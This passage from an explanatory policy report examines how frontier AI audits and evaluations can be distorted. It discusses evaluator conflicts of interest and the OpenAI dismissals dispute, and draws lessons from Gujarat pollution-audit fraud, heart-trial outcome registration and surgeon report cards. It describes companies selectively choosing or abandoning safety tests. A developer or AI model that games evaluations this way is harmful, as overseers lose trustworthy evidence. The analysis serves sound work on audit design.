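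The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been a normal part of the job until the week before. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for their warnings about AI.

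OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said that it had acted after an investigation, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Distinguishing an ordinary breach of confidentiality from normal cooperation with an outside evaluator would require seeing the messages or documents in question and the rules in force when the researchers shared them. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and a safety researcher can be sincere and still break the rules.

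The claim about deterrence doesn't depend on who is right, because even a justified dismissal can frighten people who aren't sure what is allowed. The letter is the only direct evidence for the claim. The people who wrote it knew their colleagues well, but they also had an interest in showing that OpenAI had done harm.

Clear rules would help in either case. Employees on OpenAI's approved lists know they may talk, which is safer for them than guessing. The lists do little for an employee who isn't on one and wants to report something managers would rather keep quiet, because the company will learn of the contact before any serious conversation starts. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the cyber incidents instead allowed employees to share confidential information.

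### What evaluators leave out of their own reports

Evaluators also decide what to reveal about themselves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much and what kind of access they had to the model. They proposed that every report include a card stating who the evaluators are, what they set out to assess, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They also found that most regulations and policy frameworks gave little guidance on what to report about these subjects.

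These gaps matter because a reader who can't see the evidence has to judge the evaluator instead. METR's November assessment fills many of them by disclosing the length of the work, the kinds of data METR saw, the redactions and the lack of payment. The study of existing reports came out more than a year earlier, so it may describe practices that the leading evaluators have since improved. Nobody appears to have repeated it on reports from 2026.

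Conflicts of interest are harder to disclose than dates and access, because many don't involve a fee. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. At Anthropic, it used that access mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that relies on free access to the best models for its daily work could come to depend on a company without receiving any money.

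METR also needs companies to keep inviting it back. In its report on the four-company pilot, it admitted that this had affected its decisions, including whether to offer companies a silent exit and how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid encouraging comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. Ordinary evaluation reports don't disclose such choices.

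Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Helping OpenAI's researchers fix their models is fine, as long as nobody counts it as independent scrutiny.

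Transluce's six-week pilot inside OpenAI was due to start in early December 2026, and the two organisations plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and "cool off periods". Transluce has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, when it reports on the pilot.

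## Experiments on auditing and disclosure in other industries

None of the AI cases has a control group. OpenAI improved its gpt-oss tests after outsiders reviewed them, but no one can observe how it would have tested the same model without that review. A regulator would also struggle to run a controlled experiment, because only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies, and comparing six companies with six others would detect only a very large effect. Stronger causal evidence has to come from industries with hundreds of similar firms or many thousands of similar decisions.

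### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

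Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
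- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found 19 per cent. The auditors appear to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting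 attention.

The cluster could have an innocent explanation. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would also have clustered below the limit, but they didn't.

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits for all pollutants, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

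| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore eliminated about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, but some cheating or carelessness remained. For particulate matter, auditors under the reformed system still put 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band, while the colleges put 14 per cent there.

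Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This is a substantial difference because readings varied enormously. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

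The share of plants within the limits hardly changed, since nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. This is probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

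### Which part of the reform worked

The trial measured only the effect of the whole package, because every reformed plant got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays.

Of the reforms, bonuses for accuracy have the best separate evidence, because they began a year after the others. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This comparison over time isn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

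The trial rules out some other explanations. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed one, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone can't explain the difference either, because a firm could have spent the money on better work at all its plants.

### Could AI auditing copy the reform?

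Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the developer will hire the auditor, just as the audited company did under Gujarat's old system. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no fee, so it is under less of this pressure.

Repeated readings would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could give each of a company's tests an independent 20 per cent chance of being rerun by a second team. If the company had distorted the results of ten tests, the chance that none of them would be rerun is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Repeated tests also suit AI better than chimney emissions, because a saved version of a model stays the same until the second team tests it, while emissions change from day to day.

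A mismatch between an original result and a recheck would be harder to interpret in AI testing than it was in Gujarat's pollution audits. The colleges that rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap was good evidence of false reporting. When METR and Anthropic got very different RE-Bench scores from the same Claude model, the most likely explanation was that they had run the tests differently.

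Even perfect agreement between two teams would show only that both had run the test in the same way. A virology score is a rough substitute for how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which nobody can measure afterwards, whereas a pollution limit applies to the harmful substance itself. This makes accuracy pay, the part of the reform with the best separate evidence, hard to apply, because somebody has to know the right answer before they can pay evaluators for getting close to it. Evaluators could instead receive a bonus for scores that others can reproduce, but those scores might consistently measure the wrong thing.

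Random assignment would also run into a shortage of auditors in AI. Forty-two firms audited the plants in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it had room for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given METR access, and few other groups have comparable experience. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for AI companies. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, but they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

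Secrecy also matters more in AI than in pollution auditing. A competitor can learn little about how a factory dyes cloth from a chimney reading. But METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on details that the company thought could speed up its competitors, and each time a check was repeated, another group of people would see such details.

Finally, the reform worked under a regulator that imposed penalties. About one plant in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the trial. An honest AI audit might change much less if the only penalty is a modest fine for departing from a framework the company wrote itself.

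### Heart trials that named their main outcome

Gujarat's plants and auditors knew the legal limits before anyone took a reading. An AI company can decide which results matter after seeing them, much as medical researchers once could.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials. All the later trials had publicly registered their main outcome before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

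Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end, nearly half the trials could have reported a success. Chance alone often produces such successes. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

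This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat trial. Registration began for every trial in the sample at the same time, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care kept improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they say their design cannot prove cause.

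For AI, the study suggests that companies should publish the decisive tests and scores before they start testing. A company that wants to release a model needs a test that the model fails, so it is tempted to favor tests with that result, the opposite of the temptation in medicine. OpenAI may have had good reasons to rely so heavily on ProtocolQA for gpt-oss, but outsiders can't check because it never published its thresholds.

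A register of planned tests would work less smoothly for AI than for clinical trials. Death remains a sensible outcome to measure throughout a five-year heart trial, but an AI test can become too easy to be informative between one model and the next, so companies would have to amend their entries often. That is tolerable if each change has a public date and a reason, because readers could then see whether a company dropped a test before or after its model passed.

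### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Publishing results can also change what people do to get good ones. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

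After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier relative to patients elsewhere than before, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery. Their death rate within a year of the operation also fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier researchers had taken similar figures as a sign of better care, but the change in patients could help explain the fall.

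Both states adjusted the death rates for patients' health, but a surgeon can see risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients who look equally ill on paper. She can tell that 80 of them have a 2 per cent risk of dying and the other 20 have a 15 per cent risk, so she expects 4.6 deaths. If she turns away ten of the riskier patients and treats ten safer ones instead, she expects 3.3. Her published death rate should fall by more than a quarter, even though her surgery is no better.

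Dranove and colleagues looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation, to find out what happened to patients whom surgeons might have avoided. Hospitals can't easily turn away emergency patients, so the make-up of this group should not have changed. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 9 per cent. The evidence on their death rates was mixed. Costs went up, and healthier patients gained little.

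The report cards' one good effect was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues say the long-run effects could be positive if hospitals invest in better care or weak surgeons stop operating. The study wasn't randomised, but its results on bypass surgery and heart failure held when the comparison was limited to three nearby states.

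An AI company could respond to rankings by avoiding the tests most likely to go badly, or by declaring that a model is not advanced enough to need a report. There is no proof that a company has done either to protect its score. But the companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without anyone announcing it, which would allow similar selection.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, including people who never have the operation. The AI equivalent would be a list of every dangerous-capability test that a company started on every model, including models it keeps for itself and tests it abandoned. This would be difficult to enforce because there is no record of a test that nobody ran, whereas the patients whom surgeons turned away still appeared in Medicare's records.

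### Companies that disclose the harmless part

A report can also be accurate and long but leave out most of what matters. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied this in environmental reports covering 2004 to 2007 from 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries.

An earlier version of the paper, by Marquis and Toffel, explains their measure with a railway company that produces 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22. It has disclosed 81 per cent of the relevant items. But those 22 account for only 51 per cent of the environmental damage it causes, because the five missing items are among the worst. The measure of selective disclosure is the difference between the two:

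0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30

A positive number means a company looks more open than it is. The researchers found that more damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they faced more outside scrutiny. They argue that these companies expect to be checked and fear getting caught.

This finding is encouraging for critics of AI companies, but it is only a correlation. The researchers inferred scrutiny from features of a company's home country, such as the number of environmental groups per million people and the strength of civil liberties. They also estimated environmental damage largely from each company's revenue in different industries, so a clean steelmaker and a dirty one of the same size could get similar estimates.

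The measure has a more serious limitation for anyone worried about minimal reporting: a company that publishes nothing scores 0 − 0 and one that publishes everything scores 1 − 1, so both look perfectly honest. Marquis and Toffel got nearly the same results when they excluded the companies that published nothing. This makes the finding about selectivity more reliable, but it can't show whether scrutiny leads some companies to publish nothing.

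Scoring AI reports this way would still be useful. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company can make up for missing risk results with details of its distribution policy, and a weighted score would show when this happens. The weights would be hard to choose, though. The environmental researchers could use published estimates of what a tonne of each pollutant costs society, but nobody has a comparable estimate for leaving out a bioweapons test.

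### What this means for the Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would see more private information, rely less on what the company told them, and examine the whole organisation as well as its models.

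Access alone does not ensure honest audits. Auditors in Gujarat could enter plants and measure the pollution themselves, but they still filed false readings because honest ones hurt their business. An AI auditor with full access and the same incentives might do no better.

The proposal deals with incentives through separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between companies and audit firms. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Of these rules, the Gujarat trial most directly supports the one on contracts. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The trial is a good reason to make auditors' pay a central part of the scheme, and to change who chooses the auditor at the same time.

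They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had that power but little reliable information about which auditors were lying. The new body would therefore need to repeat some of the auditors' work, since checking their paperwork would not have caught the invented readings in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures, which would make it harder for a company to pick a convenient test. The heart trials suggest that auditors should also commit to their measures in advance. The proposal would also have findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, far less than the year that a Gujarat audit covered.

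Much of the proposal relies on customers, insurers and governments to make audits worth having, and it raises the concern that careful companies will bear the cost while others stay away. The Gujarat data suggest that this concern is justified. Audits there were compulsory, and a plant that filed no report risked closure, yet about 30 per cent of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. Some had closed or thought they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that filed no report.
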